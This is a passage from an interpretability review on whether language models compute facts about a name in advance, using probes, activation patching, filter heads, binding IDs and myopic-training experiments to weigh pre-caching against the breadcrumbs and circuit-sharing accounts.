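Here s(e) is the name's vector, and J(i) describes how the model's final vector responds to small changes in the vector of a reference name of the same type, such as another country. A second form first subtracts the reference name's vector from s(e) to highlight what distinguishes the name from others of its type. Both forms rank every token in the vocabulary.

Rohweder and colleagues then asked the model ordinary questions about the same names and checked how high its answers were in this ranking. Across 28 relations, the lens's score for each relation had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the faithfulness of that relation's linear embedding, even though the lens was given no relations or example answers. The last column of the table below shows how often the correct answer appeared when the model wrote freely about the name.

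| Relation | Linear embedding matches the model | Median rank of the answer in the lens | Answer appears in free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| City's country | 89% | 3 | 96% |
| Country's capital | 87.5% | 7 | 29% |
| Person's sport | 95% | 17 | 69% |
| Person's occupation | 71% | 550 | 25% |
| Company's headquarters | 54% | 17,000 | 23% |
| Country's currency | 40% | 31,000 | 20% |
| Person's father | 7.5% | 5,100 | 11% |

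Only some facts therefore seem to be available before the question is asked. A country's capital is easy to read from the embedding of its name, but its currency is not. Similarly, a person's sport is easy to read, but their father's name is not. The result for capitals is 7 out of only 8 test countries. The result for fathers is hard to interpret because faithfulness compares what is read from the embedding with the model's own answer, whether or not that answer is right. If OLMo is guessing, there may be no stored fact to read.

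*Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) warns that relations with few possible answers can look more readable than they are, because a linear map can score well by repeating a default answer. In the paper's tests, the maps beat that strategy by 33 to 37 percentage points, so they did read something specific to the subject. But in OLMo, the first token of the answer about a person's university was "University" for 54 of 91 people, which inflates the faithfulness score for that relation.

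The correlation with faithfulness was positive in all seven models that Rohweder and colleagues tested, ranging from 0.43 to 0.74 for the version of the lens that subtracts reference names. The ordinary logit lens did at least as well in three of the models. Geva's attributes rate did not predict faithfulness in any of them, with correlations at or below zero. A particular fact may therefore not be easy to read from a vector, even if the vector contains many related words.

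Another experiment tested whether the name supplies the same information for different questions. Rohweder and colleagues took 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, and split each linear embedding into a part that depends on the country, βWs, and a constant, b. The embedding for capitals gave the right answer for 12 countries. When they replaced its country part with the one from the embedding for largest cities, it still gave 12 correct capitals. The reverse swap reduced the number of correct largest cities from 12 to 8. Neither constant alone produced any of the cities. The name seems to supply much of the same information for both questions, while the constant determines whether the answer is a capital or a largest city.

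*The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* supports this on a larger scale. It applies the linear decoder for each relation to the subjects of every other relation, and concludes that the decoders extract recurring, coarse-grained properties instead of distinct relations. A model may therefore prepare fewer features for a name than the number of questions they can help answer, so decoding twenty relations doesn't show that the model prepared twenty separate features.

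Probes trained on many examples can recover other facts too. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) trains a linear probe for each relation and tests it on names the probe has not seen. The score is the average of one divided by the rank of the right answer, so 1 is perfect and an answer in second place scores 0.5. The best layer scored 0.69 for people, 0.58 for companies and 0.44 for films. Recovery is uneven here too, and the probes can't show which of the facts the model uses.

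### When the name reaches the answer position

*Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) measures when the relation and the name each start to control the answer. It covers four models with about 3 to 8 billion parameters and eight kinds of prompt, including capitals, languages and past tenses.

Suppose one prompt asks for the capital of France and another for the language of Japan. Agarwal copied the vector at the final position from the second prompt into the first. Copying it in the middle layers typically produced "French", the answer to the second prompt's question about the first prompt's country, while copying it in late layers typically produced "Japanese". At the best layer for each model, the model answered the second prompt's question about the first prompt's country 79% to 86% of the time and gave the second prompt's original answer at most 11% of the time.

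In the middle layers, the final position thus carries the question but is not yet tied to a particular country, which Agarwal calls deferred entity commitment. By the paper's main criterion, the relation takes control 10 to 16 layers before the entity does, and the entity takes control only between about 63% and 89% of the way through the network. The model therefore has many layers in which it can enrich the name before the final position uses it.

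The model computed the vector at "France" in a prompt about the capital, yet that vector could still support the answer "French" to a question about the language, so it was not limited to information about the capital. It may have contained "French" already, or just enough about France for later layers to work out the language.

Agarwal's other main experiment copied the vector at the name itself. Replacing the vector for "France" with the one for "Japan" changed the answer 90% to 100% of the time in early and middle layers, and Agarwal concludes that the entity's information is available early. But in the first layers, a name's vector is little more than the word's embedding, so copying it is almost the same as editing the prompt. Success there shows that the country's identity is available, but a network that retrieved facts about the country only after reading the question would give the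 same result.

A model can also learn a fact and still fail to retrieve it when asked. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) reports experiments in which models learned facts in a fixed wording and were then given requests in different wordings. Retrieval succeeded 2% of the time when only the last word before the answer matched the training text, and 97% of the time when the last four words matched. Adding an unrelated 30-token passage before the request did not change which wordings worked. Adding a single direction to the model's activations near the answer improved retrieval across different requests and kinds of fact. These results suggest that retrieval often fails because something is missing from the request, and that a failed answer is weak evidence that the name's vector lacks the fact.

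### Dates that come before the name

If part of the question comes before the name, the model can use that part while retrieving facts. In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) studied prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". The correct answer is Real Madrid, but it becomes Juventus if the year, which they call a temporal anchor, is changed to 2020. They tested four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using only facts that a model got right for at least two years with different answers.

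The researchers copied the vector at the name's last token from the prompt with one year into the prompt with the other. In the example, copying from 2010 to 2020 would make Real Madrid more likely and Juventus less likely. Scores for other years' answers changed little. A general shift towards a year, estimated from other people and organisations, reproduced at most about a quarter of the effect. The year had therefore changed what the model retrieved about the particular person or organisation.

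At "Ronaldo", the model has read the year but not "played for". The example queries at the start of each prompt concern other relations, so they don't reveal this one, although they do suggest that the answer will be something that changes over time. Yet the name's vector already favours the team for the right year. This is good evidence that the model retrieves facts before it has read which one is needed, and adjusts them to the context it has read so far.

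The final position can also read the year directly, and MLP sublayers in the upper layers then turn it into a preference for the right answer. Niwa and colleagues enabled and blocked the two routes separately. The effects were nearly additive, and most queries benefited from both routes. The route through the name accounted for 64% to 75% of the combined effect for questions about an office that someone held, but only 20% to 46% for questions about sports teams. The same model can thus do more of the computation in advance for one kind of fact than for another.

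These experiments always include a year, so they don't show what the model retrieves without one. If the model still represents several teams at "Ronaldo" when no year is given, then adding a year narrows down teams it has already retrieved. If it represents only the most famous team, then adding a year changes which team it looks up. Running the same prompts without a year and probing for every team would show which is the case.

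### Whether retrieving facts at a name pays at once

All these results fit a simpler explanation than preparation for later questions. Text often mentions a subject's attributes right after its name, as in "Beats Music, the streaming service that Apple bought". A model that has retrieved "Apple" at the name can predict such text better. On the breadcrumbs account, the model retrieves attributes because they help with this immediate prediction.

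"Immediate" can mean that "Apple" helps predict the very next token, which requires no pre-caching, or that it helps only with a token six places later, which does. The second case is speculative in a modest sense, since the sentence might have turned to the company's founders instead. But preparing for the rest of a sentence requires much less foresight than preparing for an open-ended question at the end of a document.

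The most relevant controlled evidence comes from Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*. They trained small transformers on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography had six sentences, which gave the person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. They probed the models at the word just before the first of these facts. The table gives the probe accuracy for three of the six facts.

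| Biographies used in training | Birth date | University | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One version, fixed order, pronouns after the first sentence | 100% | 38% | about 2% |
| Five wordings, fixed order, pronouns | 100% | 44% | 5.5% |
| Five wordings, fixed order, full name in every sentence | 100% | 98.7% | 98.1% |
| Five wordings, shuffled order, pronouns | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Always guessing the most common answer | 8.3% | 37% | 1.5% |

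In the first row, the birth date always comes first, and it is the only one of the three facts that the probe can read well above the baseline. When the sentences are shuffled, any fact may follow the name, and the model retrieves all of them.

The two middle rows are a closer comparison. In both, the employer appears in the fifth sentence, so the loss there could have rewarded the model for retrieving it at the first mention of the name. With pronouns, the model hardly learned to do this. When the full name also began the fifth sentence, the model learned to retrieve the employer, and the fact became readable near the first mention too. Circuit sharing explains this well, because weights trained to retrieve the employer where it is about to appear also run wherever else the name occurs.

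This favours the simpler explanation, but it doesn't rule out pre-caching in general. With a fixed order and pronouns, the model could predict the employer from the facts in between, such as a particular combination of birth date and university, so preparing anything at the name would have helped little. Allen-Zhu and Li's probes also make a small change to the input embeddings, which may alter what the network computes, so they are not purely linear readings of the original model.

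How the model stores facts strongly affects how well it answers later questions. Allen-Zhu and Li fine-tuned the models on questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half. The model answered 9.7% of the questions correctly after training on one fixed biography per person, and 96.6% after training on five varied and shuffled biographies per person. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) also describes random sentence order as critical in its experiments with biographies. Text on the internet varies in a similar way, so large models would learn to attach many facts to a name even if questions at the end of long documents contributed nothing to their training.

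The model retrieves only some facts about a name, which fits this too. Rohweder and colleagues counted how many documents in OLMo's training data mention both the name and the answer. Relations with more such documents tended to have more faithful linear embeddings, with a correlation of 0.46. But they did not account for how far apart the name and answer are. Comparing mentions of the answer within the first dozen tokens after the name with mentions hundreds of tokens later would be more informative. If only nearby mentions predict what a name's vector contains, preparation for distant questions probably plays little part. The entity lens is a poor tool for this comparison because its prompt, "is known for", favours facts that people mention straight after a name.

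A deletion test in an existing model would be more direct if it measured the damage to predictions at several distances. For "Beats Music", a researcher would remove the direction for "Apple" and, over many ordinary texts, record the average loss on the next token, the rest of the sentence, and the answer to a question several paragraphs later. If only the distant answer got worse, that would rule out the breadcrumbs account for this fact, but circuit sharing would remain possible.

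Training a model on invented biographies could rule out that possibility. Each name would be followed by a long passage that mentions none of the person's facts, then a question about a randomly chosen one that doesn't repeat the name. Retrieving the facts at the name would then never help the model predict nearby text, and the passage would give it no other way to infer the answer. If probes found all the facts at the name, and deleting them there made the later answers worse, the model would have learned to prepare them for the question. If the activations at the name encoded only the person's identity, and the model looked up the requested fact at the end, it would have learned the lazy strategy.

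## Searching a list when the question comes before or after it

To find out what a model computes in advance, researchers can give it the same task twice, once with the question after the material and once with the question before it. Sharma and colleagues, who applied the terms eager and lazy evaluation to language models, did this with short lists. In one prompt, they list a bus, a peach, a scooter, a phone and a pen, then ask for the fruit. They call this a filter task, after the programming function that keeps the items in a collection that meet a criterion. Most of their results come from Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers. It found the right item 99.3% of the time in either order, but used a different method for each.

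### Filter heads

When the question comes last, certain attention heads in the middle layers put most of their weight on the item that fits. Sharma and colleagues named them filter heads and tested whether their query vectors carry the criterion. They asked the model for the fruit among a cherry, a knife, a pair of pants and an ambulance, and saved one head's query at the last token. They then substituted this query when asking for the vehicle among a binder, a peach, a watch, a scooter and a phone. The head's attention moved from the scooter to the peach, although the prompt still specified a vehicle.

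Changing a single head often left the model's answer the same because other heads do similar work. The researchers therefore searched for a small set of heads to change together and found 79, fewer than 2% of the total. When they copied all 79 queries, the model favored the item that fit the copied criterion in 86.3% of cases (a causality score of 0.863). The model also depends on these heads. When the researchers let these heads read only the marker at the start of the text, accuracy fell from 100% to 22.5% on questions the model normally gets right. Disabling 79 random heads left accuracy at 99.6%.

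Copying a query into another prompt worked in 410 of 512 cases even when nothing in the first list fit the question. This suggests that the query carries the criterion "fruit" and not an answer such as "cherry", which might also lead the model to choose a peach over a scooter because a cherry resembles a peach more. Criteria can also be added together. When the researchers summed a fruit query and a vehicle query and put the result into a prompt that asked for something else, the model chose the one item that was either a fruit or a vehicle in 334 of 512 cases. A query that reads the keys linearly would produce this result, so a criterion such as "red or a fruit, but not both" would be a harder test.

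### What the items contain before the question

In a further test, Sharma and colleagues copied the fruit query as before and also swapped the keys of two items in the second list, such as the peach and the watch. The model chose the watch in 432 of 552 cases. The keys therefore contain the information the model uses to find the fruit. Because the question comes after the list, the model must have computed that information before reading the question.

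The items' vectors barely depend on the list either. The researchers replaced the vectors at every item with vectors for the same word from unrelated text, and accuracy was still 96.1%.

When the question comes after the list, the vector at "peach" thus contains the property "fruit" but doesn't mark the peach as the item to choose. The model computes general properties in advance and matches them to a particular criterion only after reading that criterion. Computing that a peach is a fruit is not very speculative, because it helps predict ordinary text about peaches whether or not a question follows.

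Some properties seem better prepared than others. The table shows how often the transfer worked for different criteria, using the heads found with object categories.

| Criterion | Transfer works | With a hint before the list |
|---|---|---|
| Object category | 86.3% | – |
| Person's profession | 83.6% | – |
| Landmark's country | 57.6% | 67.0% |
| Person's nationality | 50.4% | 62.5% |
| Rhyme | 4.1% | – |

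The hint was a line such as "Recall the nationality of these people:". If the vectors at the names had already contained each nationality in a form the heads could read, the hint should have made little difference. The hint probably changed what the model retrieved at each name, as the years did in the prompts of Niwa and colleagues. Yet the model answered 99.2% of the nationality questions correctly without a hint, so it can also find nationalities in ways this test doesn't capture.

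The failure on rhymes could mean that the vectors don't contain information about how a word sounds, or that the model uses other heads to read it. So the failure doesn't show that the model computes rhymes only when asked.

### The match flag

When the question came before the list, copying queries from one prompt to another almost never worked. Sharma and colleagues propose that in this case the model checks each item while processing it and stores the result in the item's vectors as a match flag. This is eager evaluation, but it isn't speculative, because the model has already read the question.

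If the model relies on these flags, it should do badly without them. When the question came first, replacing the items' vectors with ones from unrelated text cut accuracy to 46.1%, though the same replacement had hardly mattered when the question came last.

A stronger test moves the flag to the wrong item. Sharma and colleagues illustrate it with a list of a watch, a peach, a truck, a monkey and a knife. The procedure works like this:

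1. Start with a prompt that asks for the fruit and then gives the list. The peach should carry the flag.
2. Run the model on a prompt that asks for an animal. Save the vectors at "monkey" from every layer and put them in place of the vectors at "monkey" in the fruit prompt.
3. Replace the vectors at the other four items with ones from prompts that ask for something they are not, such as furniture. Only the monkey now has a flag.
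4. Take the vectors at the last two tokens of a prompt that asks for the vehicle, and copy them into the fruit prompt at a single layer. Repeat this for each layer.

When the researchers made the last change in early to middle layers, the model chose the flagged item, the monkey, which was not the answer to either the fruit question or the vehicle question. When they made it in late layers, the model chose the truck, because the copied vectors already contained the answer to the vehicle question.

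This result is hard to explain without a flag. The fruit prompt still contained its original question and vectors for the word "peach", so a model that compared the question with each item's general properties should not have chosen the monkey. The monkey's vectors came from a prompt about animals but led the model to choose it in a prompt about fruit, so they must carry a general signal that the item matches, whatever the criterion was.

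The same procedure had almost no effect when the question came last, but this is weak evidence. The causal mask prevents the items' vectors from containing a flag for a later question, so there was nothing to move. Replacing the items' vectors with vectors from unrelated text is a better comparison, because it changed them in both orders.

### Two routes in parallel

Sharma and colleagues copied the filter heads' queries from question-first prompts into question-last prompts, where they selected the right item 39.8% of the time. The heads must therefore still represent the criterion to some extent, even when the model mostly relies on flags. Circuit sharing easily explains this. *Look Before You Leap* (2023) describes a similar transfer with stories. That transfer copies whole vectors from middle layers, including from prompts with the question before the story to prompts with the question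 after it.

The items' vectors also keep their general properties. When the researchers copied the vectors at the last two tokens from one question-first prompt to another, the item that fit the copied criterion scored higher, especially in layers 30 to 55. It never scored higher than the item with the flag, but its score could rise only if its vectors still contained a property that the question before the list had not asked about. Similarly, in Gemma 2 27B, queries from question-last prompts selected the right item in question-first prompts 41.2% of the time.

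When the model reads the question first, it therefore adds a flag but keeps the features that the flag makes unnecessary. The breadcrumbs account and circuit sharing both predict this result, but the result doesn't rule out pre-caching.

A forum post, *"Correct Answer Features" Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities*, argues that flags can't be the main way models answer multiple-choice questions. In three pairings of a Llama 3 model with a question type, the attention heads that contribute most directly to the right answer were nearly the same whether the question or the options came first. Since flags are impossible when the options come first, the post infers that the models mainly use another method in both orders. However, it acknowledges that the same heads could produce the answer in both orders while relying on different information to find it. The planted flag is stronger evidence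 because it changes that information directly. The post also points out that some questions rule out flags even when the question comes first. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the model can't mark the first hand as the winner before it has read the second.

Filter heads also don't explain how the model does every list task. Disabling the heads found for counting lowered accuracy only to 89.8%, and disabling those for checking whether a list contains a certain kind of item lowered it only to 98.6%, so the model must handle these tasks largely in other ways. Sharma and colleagues found filter heads in all four models they examined, but the models came from only two families, Llama and Gemma, and the prompts followed a few fixed templates.

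### Looking up facts from a story

The model learned during training that a peach is a fruit, but when a story introduces new facts, it has to record which attribute belongs to which entity. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes that models do this with binding IDs, vectors that mark an entity and its attribute as belonging together.

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traced such a process in Llama 3 70B. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. While processing the story, the model gives each person, container and drink an ordering ID, which records whether it was the first or second of its kind to appear. It then copies the IDs of the person and the container to the position of the drink.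 After the question, the final position uses these IDs to identify the correct drink, and retrieves the word itself only in layers 52 to 56.

The researchers took the final position's vector from another story, in which the answer was the first drink, tea, and copied it into the original story. When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the answer changed from "coffee" to "beer", the first drink in the original story. The vector at those layers carried the drink's place in the order, not the word. When they copied it after layer 56, the answer became "tea".

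The model thus links the facts in advance and retrieves the answer when asked. Prakash and colleagues suggest that training favours this because a model can't answer every possible question in advance, but it can store useful information with an address for finding it. These links are a better candidate for pre-caching than the meaning of "peach", since an ordering ID seems to help little in predicting the next word. The experiments don't test this, though, and the links might help predict the rest of the story even if no question follows.

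Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, found a similar separation between where a fact is and what it contains. The prompts list facts such as "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear." Zhou measured how the vector at the last token changes when the question moves from one fact to another, and averaged this change over many lists. Adding the average to a question about a new list of four facts led Qwen2.5 7B to answer with the intended fact 84.1% of the time, Gemma 3 4B 53.9% and Llama 3.1 8B 36.2%. The new list had different names and foods, so the added vector could not have supplied the answer, only the information about which fact to read.

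Models can look facts up by their order, but *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh et al., 2025) describes two other methods. One uses the name in the question, and the other uses a pointer to the answer word itself. All these methods retrieve an answer from the earlier text, so the model doesn't need to work out the answer to each possible question beforehand.

### Keeping track of changes

A lazy strategy is harder when the story changes the facts, because the model has to apply every change after reading the question. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used stories that put objects into seven boxes, move some and remove others, and end with a phrase such as "Box 1 contains the". They probed CodeLlama 13B at the last token. For objects mentioned in the story, the probes predicted whether an object was in the box in question with almost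 90% accuracy (chance was about 50%). Probes for each object's location, whichever box it was in, stayed below 30% (chance was about 12%).

Probes also could not read a box's updated contents from the model's activations at the sentences that changed them. The model therefore seems to work out one box's contents when it reaches a query about that box, instead of keeping all seven up to date, though it could be keeping a record that linear probes miss.

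The model does some of the work in advance. When a sentence removes a jar from Box 2, the model's first layers mark the word "jar" as removed. When Tang and colleagues erased this mark, the model included the object in its answer again. The mark that affects the answer applies to the object and not to a particular box, so they predicted that if a story says to remove a hat from Box 0 but the only hat is in Box 3, the model would wrongly omit the hat when listing what is in Box 3. CodeLlama did so in 84% of such cases and Llama 3.1 70B in 49%.

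Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, studied how four Gemma and Llama models handle swaps. Suppose Box R contains a rabbit and Box S a sock, and the story then swaps them. The model could record the new contents immediately, or keep the original ones and apply the swap when asked about Box R. Their results favour the second strategy. Copying vectors between stories affected the answer more at the final position than at the end of the swap sentence, and the model retrieved "sock" from where the story first mentioned it. But information about which boxes to swap passes through positions between the swap and the answer, so some preparation may happen before the question.

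The question comes last in these box stories. Asking about Box R at the start would show whether the model then updates its record of that box as it reads, just as it marks matching items in a list.

Information that a model computes early can also help with some questions and not others. *Slot Machines* (2026) reports that the tokens describing one character also carry information about the previous character. The model uses this information for certain inferences about how the two characters relate, but not to answer direct questions, such as whether anyone in the list is tall.

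## How training produces features that the next token does not need

A model that reads a story about Bob and Carla stores ordering IDs that seem to contribute little to predicting the next word. Such features appear even though training scores only next-token predictions, partly because training reduces the total loss over the whole text, L₁ + L₂ + …, where L_j is the loss on the prediction made at position j. A change to the weights that makes the vector at position 12 more useful to position 40 therefore lowers the total even if it doesn't improve the prediction at position 12.

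### Removing the reward from later positions

Wu and colleagues used myopic training to measure how much pre-caching matters. The training gradient, which records how fast the loss changes with each weight, is a sum of terms, one for each pair of positions i and j with i no later than j. Each term measures how L_j, the loss at position j, would change if the weights changed only in the computation at position i. When i and j are the same, the term improves a prediction through the computation at its own position, but when i comes earlier, it adjusts the computation there to help a later prediction. Only the terms with i earlier than j can produce pre-caching. Myopic training drops them, though later positions still learn which earlier vectors to read. The resulting increase in loss is the myopia gap.

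To check that the method works, Wu and colleagues built a task that is very hard without pre-caching. At each position n, the network receives a random number x_n and a switch z_n, which is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. It has to output

- x_n, if the switch is 0
- sin(10x_{n−1}) + sin(10x_{n−2}) + … + sin(10x_{n−10}), if the switch is 1

The sine of 10x_n never helps at position n, but it helps at any of the next ten positions where the switch is 1. A two-layer network can compute one sine per position in its first layer and add up ten of them in its second. If the first layer doesn't compute the sines in advance, the second layer has to compute all ten at once.

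| p | Chance that a given sine is ever needed | Loss, ordinary training | Loss, myopic training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10% | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 65% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 0.3 | 97% | 0.003 | 1.03 |
| 1 | 100% | 0.007 | 1.26 |

The losses are divided by p to make the rows comparable, and a network that always outputs zero scores 1.26. In every row, ordinary training succeeded and myopic training failed. In the ordinary networks, linear probes could recover sin(10x) after the first layer. The probes could not have computed it from x, because the two have almost no linear relationship.

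The top row is a clear case of speculative precomputation. The network computes a sine at every position, although about nine in ten of these sines never become useful. Training can therefore reward preparing for an event that usually doesn't happen. However, the network prepares for only one kind of event, which always requires the same function. A language model that prepares for open-ended questions also has to choose which of many functions to compute.

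### Small gaps in ordinary text

Pre-caching mattered much less when Wu and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters on ordinary text. The loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A model that could not read earlier tokens had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of context. The myopic model did slightly better than the ordinary one at the start of a text, where it could use all its computation for the next token, but fell behind as the text went on.

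A small myopia gap shows that a model can predict well without pre-caching, but an ordinary model might still do a lot of it. Wu and colleagues trained another network that read its context from the ordinary model's vectors and had to predict only the next token. If preparing for later tokens made the ordinary model much less accurate on the next one, this network should have done much better. Its loss was 3.26, only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's. They concluded that breadcrumbs explain most of what small language models pass on to later positions.

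The gap grew with size across the Pythia models tested, which ranged from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues took finished models and trained them further with either method, so the myopic versions began with whatever pre-cached features ordinary training had already produced. The gap may grow partly because this change in training disrupts larger models more.

The texts in all these language experiments were also only 64 tokens long, so a feature that helps with a question several paragraphs later could not have lowered the loss. The small gap in GPT-2 is therefore evidence only about short distances.

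### Three sources of one feature

The myopia gap describes a whole model and doesn't explain why a particular feature exists. It also leaves out circuit sharing, which myopic training doesn't prevent. Rofin and colleagues developed a way to trace one feature, at one layer and position, back to the parts of the gradient that produced it.

Let r be the vector at position i after layer k. The method computes the gradient of each loss twice, once normally and once with r treated as a constant, so that no training signal passes back through it. If ∇L_j is the normal gradient and ∇L_j^stop the one with r held constant, the three parts are

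direct = ∇L_i − ∇L_i^stop

pre-cached = Σ_{j>i} (∇L_j − ∇L_j^stop)

shared = Σ_j ∇L_j^stop

The direct part is the signal that passes through r from the prediction at the same position, and the pre-cached part is the signal that passes through r from later predictions. The shared part is everything that bypasses r, though it can still change r because the same weights run at every position. The three parts add up exactly to the full gradient. The terms with r held constant cancel, and positions before i make no difference because r can't affect their predictions.

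The shared part is a remainder, so it contains more than strict circuit sharing. For example, a later position may read position i at a layer below k. The resulting training signal encourages preparation at position i but doesn't pass through r, so the method counts it as shared. The split can therefore understate pre-caching.

#### Measuring the influence on a feature

Each part of the gradient changes millions of weights, most of which have little to do with the feature in question. Rofin and colleagues therefore measure how far each part moves the feature towards its final form. They train the model once and fit a linear probe, which gives the feature a direction w. Then they train it again from the same starting weights, with the same data in the same order. During this second run, the mismatch between the feature's current and final values is

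R = ½(w · r − w · r_final)²

The influence of one part of the gradient, G, is the dot product ∇R · G. It is positive when a training step based on that part reduces the mismatch. Adding up the influences over the whole run gives each part's total contribution to the feature. (The Adam optimiser, which they used, adjusts its steps using past gradients, so they kept a separate record of these for each part.)

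Suppose w · r is 0.2 at some step and ends up at 1. At that step, the pre-cached part of the update raises it by 0.01, the shared part raises it by 0.03, and the direct part leaves it unchanged. The mismatch then falls by about 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.032, with a quarter of that drop coming from pre-caching and three quarters from circuit sharing.

#### A running majority that nothing requires

The Majority task shows how circuit sharing produces an unused feature, in this case "the most frequent token so far". Each sequence begins with ten random tokens from a vocabulary of three, such as B A C A A B A C A B. The next ten tokens are copies of the most frequent one, here A. If several tokens tie, these ten are drawn from all of them.

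At the fifth token, the most frequent token so far is A, but this doesn't help predict the sixth, which is random. Later positions don't need the running majority either, because a single attention head at the tenth token can find the majority by reading all ten tokens. Probes could still read the running majority at the earlier positions. According to the influence measure, the shared part was mainly responsible for the feature at those positions, and the direct part was mainly responsible at the tenth token, where the feature first helps with the next prediction. The weights that find the majority at the tenth token also run at the fifth, where they produce the majority of the first five.

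Rofin and colleagues also trained versions of the network with myopic training, with separate weights for the first ten positions, or with both. The feature was weakest when they applied both, and lifting either restriction made it easier to read. Pre-caching may therefore also contribute to the feature, although the task doesn't require it. Every version solved the task with at least 96% accuracy.

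Pre-caching is essential in a variant called Conditioned Majority, where the second half repeats the token that most often followed an A. In the natural solution, the first layer marks each token that comes right after an A, and the second layer counts the marked tokens. The marks never help to predict the random tokens in the first half, so only losses at later positions can train the network to make them. Ordinary networks reached about 99% accuracy on the first output token, with or without separate weights, while both myopic versions reached 76%. The network pre-caches here without speculating, because every sequence ends with the same question.

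### Othello squares that do not affect the next move

Othello is a less artificial test. Two players take turns placing pieces on an 8-by-8 board, and a move is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's pieces in a line. Researchers have trained transformers on lists of moves and found that probes can recover the board position, which the lists don't include. Later work found this internal representation of the board unreliable, especially for distinguishing positions that allow the same next moves.

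Rofin and colleagues trained a six-layer network on random games. They called an occupied square useful if changing the owner of its piece would change which next moves are legal, and useless otherwise. Probes were less accurate on useless squares than on useful ones at every layer, and the difference grew with depth, but their accuracy on useless squares was still better than chance. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the total influence of each part of the gradient.

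| Part of the gradient | Useful squares | Useless squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

The direct part helped to produce representations of the useful squares but had no clear effect on those of the useless ones, which explains why the network represents the board unevenly. The representations of the useless squares come from the other two parts, and the midpoint of the interval for the shared part is more than three times as high as for the pre-cached part.

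The pre-cached influence on useless squares is still clearly positive, which is close to what the hypothesis describes. A square that doesn't matter for the next move may matter five moves later, but in a random game the network can't predict which squares will. Keeping track of all of them prepares it for whichever ones do. These results come from one trained network, and the influence estimates cover only the 16 central squares at every fourth turn. The influences also varied considerably between squares and stages of the game.

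### Stories, syntax and computer code

Myopic training raised the loss much more when Rofin and colleagues trained four-layer language models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. The loss was 3.29 with myopic training and 2.53 with ordinary training. The myopic model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 27 equally likely tokens, compared with 13 for the ordinary model.

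This gap is six times as large as the one in GPT-2, although the model is much smaller. Pre-caching therefore doesn't depend on size alone. A shallow network may benefit more from spreading its computation over several positions, as in the sine task. The models also trained for only 1,000 steps, so part of the gap may be because myopic training is slower.

Pre-caching contributed little to basic grammar features. Probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations worked about equally well on both kinds of model, and direct learning influenced these features much more than pre-caching did. The exception was a feature for how far into the original story a token came, which each model had to infer from the content because it received only a 64-token excerpt. In the two middle layers, pre-caching influenced this feature more than direct learning did.

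#### Immediate and delayed effects in Gemma 2

Retraining a large model to measure these influences would cost too much, so Rofin and colleagues estimated them from the finished Gemma 2 2B. They took the features that a sparse autoencoder had found at layer 15 and deleted each one at the token where it was most active. They then measured how much the model's predictions changed for the next token and for the later tokens in a short window. The ratio of the two is

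Q = total change in later predictions / change in the next prediction

If deleting a feature changes the next prediction by 0.01 and later ones by a total of 0.5, its Q is 50. Under some simplifying assumptions, Q approximates the ratio of pre-cached to direct influence near the end of training. Q can't detect circuit sharing.

Features related to code, mathematics or the structure of a text were more common at both extremes of Q. The highest value, about 13,700, belonged to a feature for class and method definitions in programs, and the lowest, 0.002, to a feature for web-page code that loads scripts and style sheets. Strengthening high-Q features made the model write more code and punctuation, but strengthening low-Q features did not. Code plausibly involves pre-caching, because a definition or an open bracket affects what can come much later. But a very large Q can also result from a next-token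 effect close to zero, so the exact values mean little.

Before this analysis, Rofin and colleagues discarded 1,819 of the 16,384 features because deleting them had too little effect on any of the predictions measured. These features are especially relevant to the hypothesis, because a feature prepared for a rare question would have little effect on predictions in most texts. A feature that was only a side effect would too, and the experiment can't distinguish the two because it measured predictions only up to ten tokens past the feature.

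Rofin and colleagues also tested whether pre-caching explains look-ahead, the ability to predict later tokens from a model's current activity. They trained a linear map to predict a token up to five places beyond the next one, then checked which features it relied on. Features with a high Q contributed less than those with a low Q. They take this as strong evidence for breadcrumbs, because look-ahead mostly draws on features that help with the next token anyway. Pre-cached features can still be important. In Conditioned Majority, the mark after an A is essential to the answer, but a linear map could not predict the answer from one mark alone.

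### Planning a word before writing it

Researchers who study planning ask a related question about text that the model itself will write. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained probes on a model's activity at the prompt that predicted properties of its whole response, such as its length or final choice. They call this planning. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) object that a probe could also predict many future tokens of a model that only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, even though writing that sequence requires no plan.

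Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for planning. The model must represent a future word, and that representation must cause it to write the word later. The same representation must also shape the words in between to suit the future word. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent "Austin" at "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop it from answering correctly. This meets the first condition but not the second, because "is" would come next whatever the capital was. Speculative precomputation needs only the first condition, so evidence against planning in this strict sense is not evidence against it.

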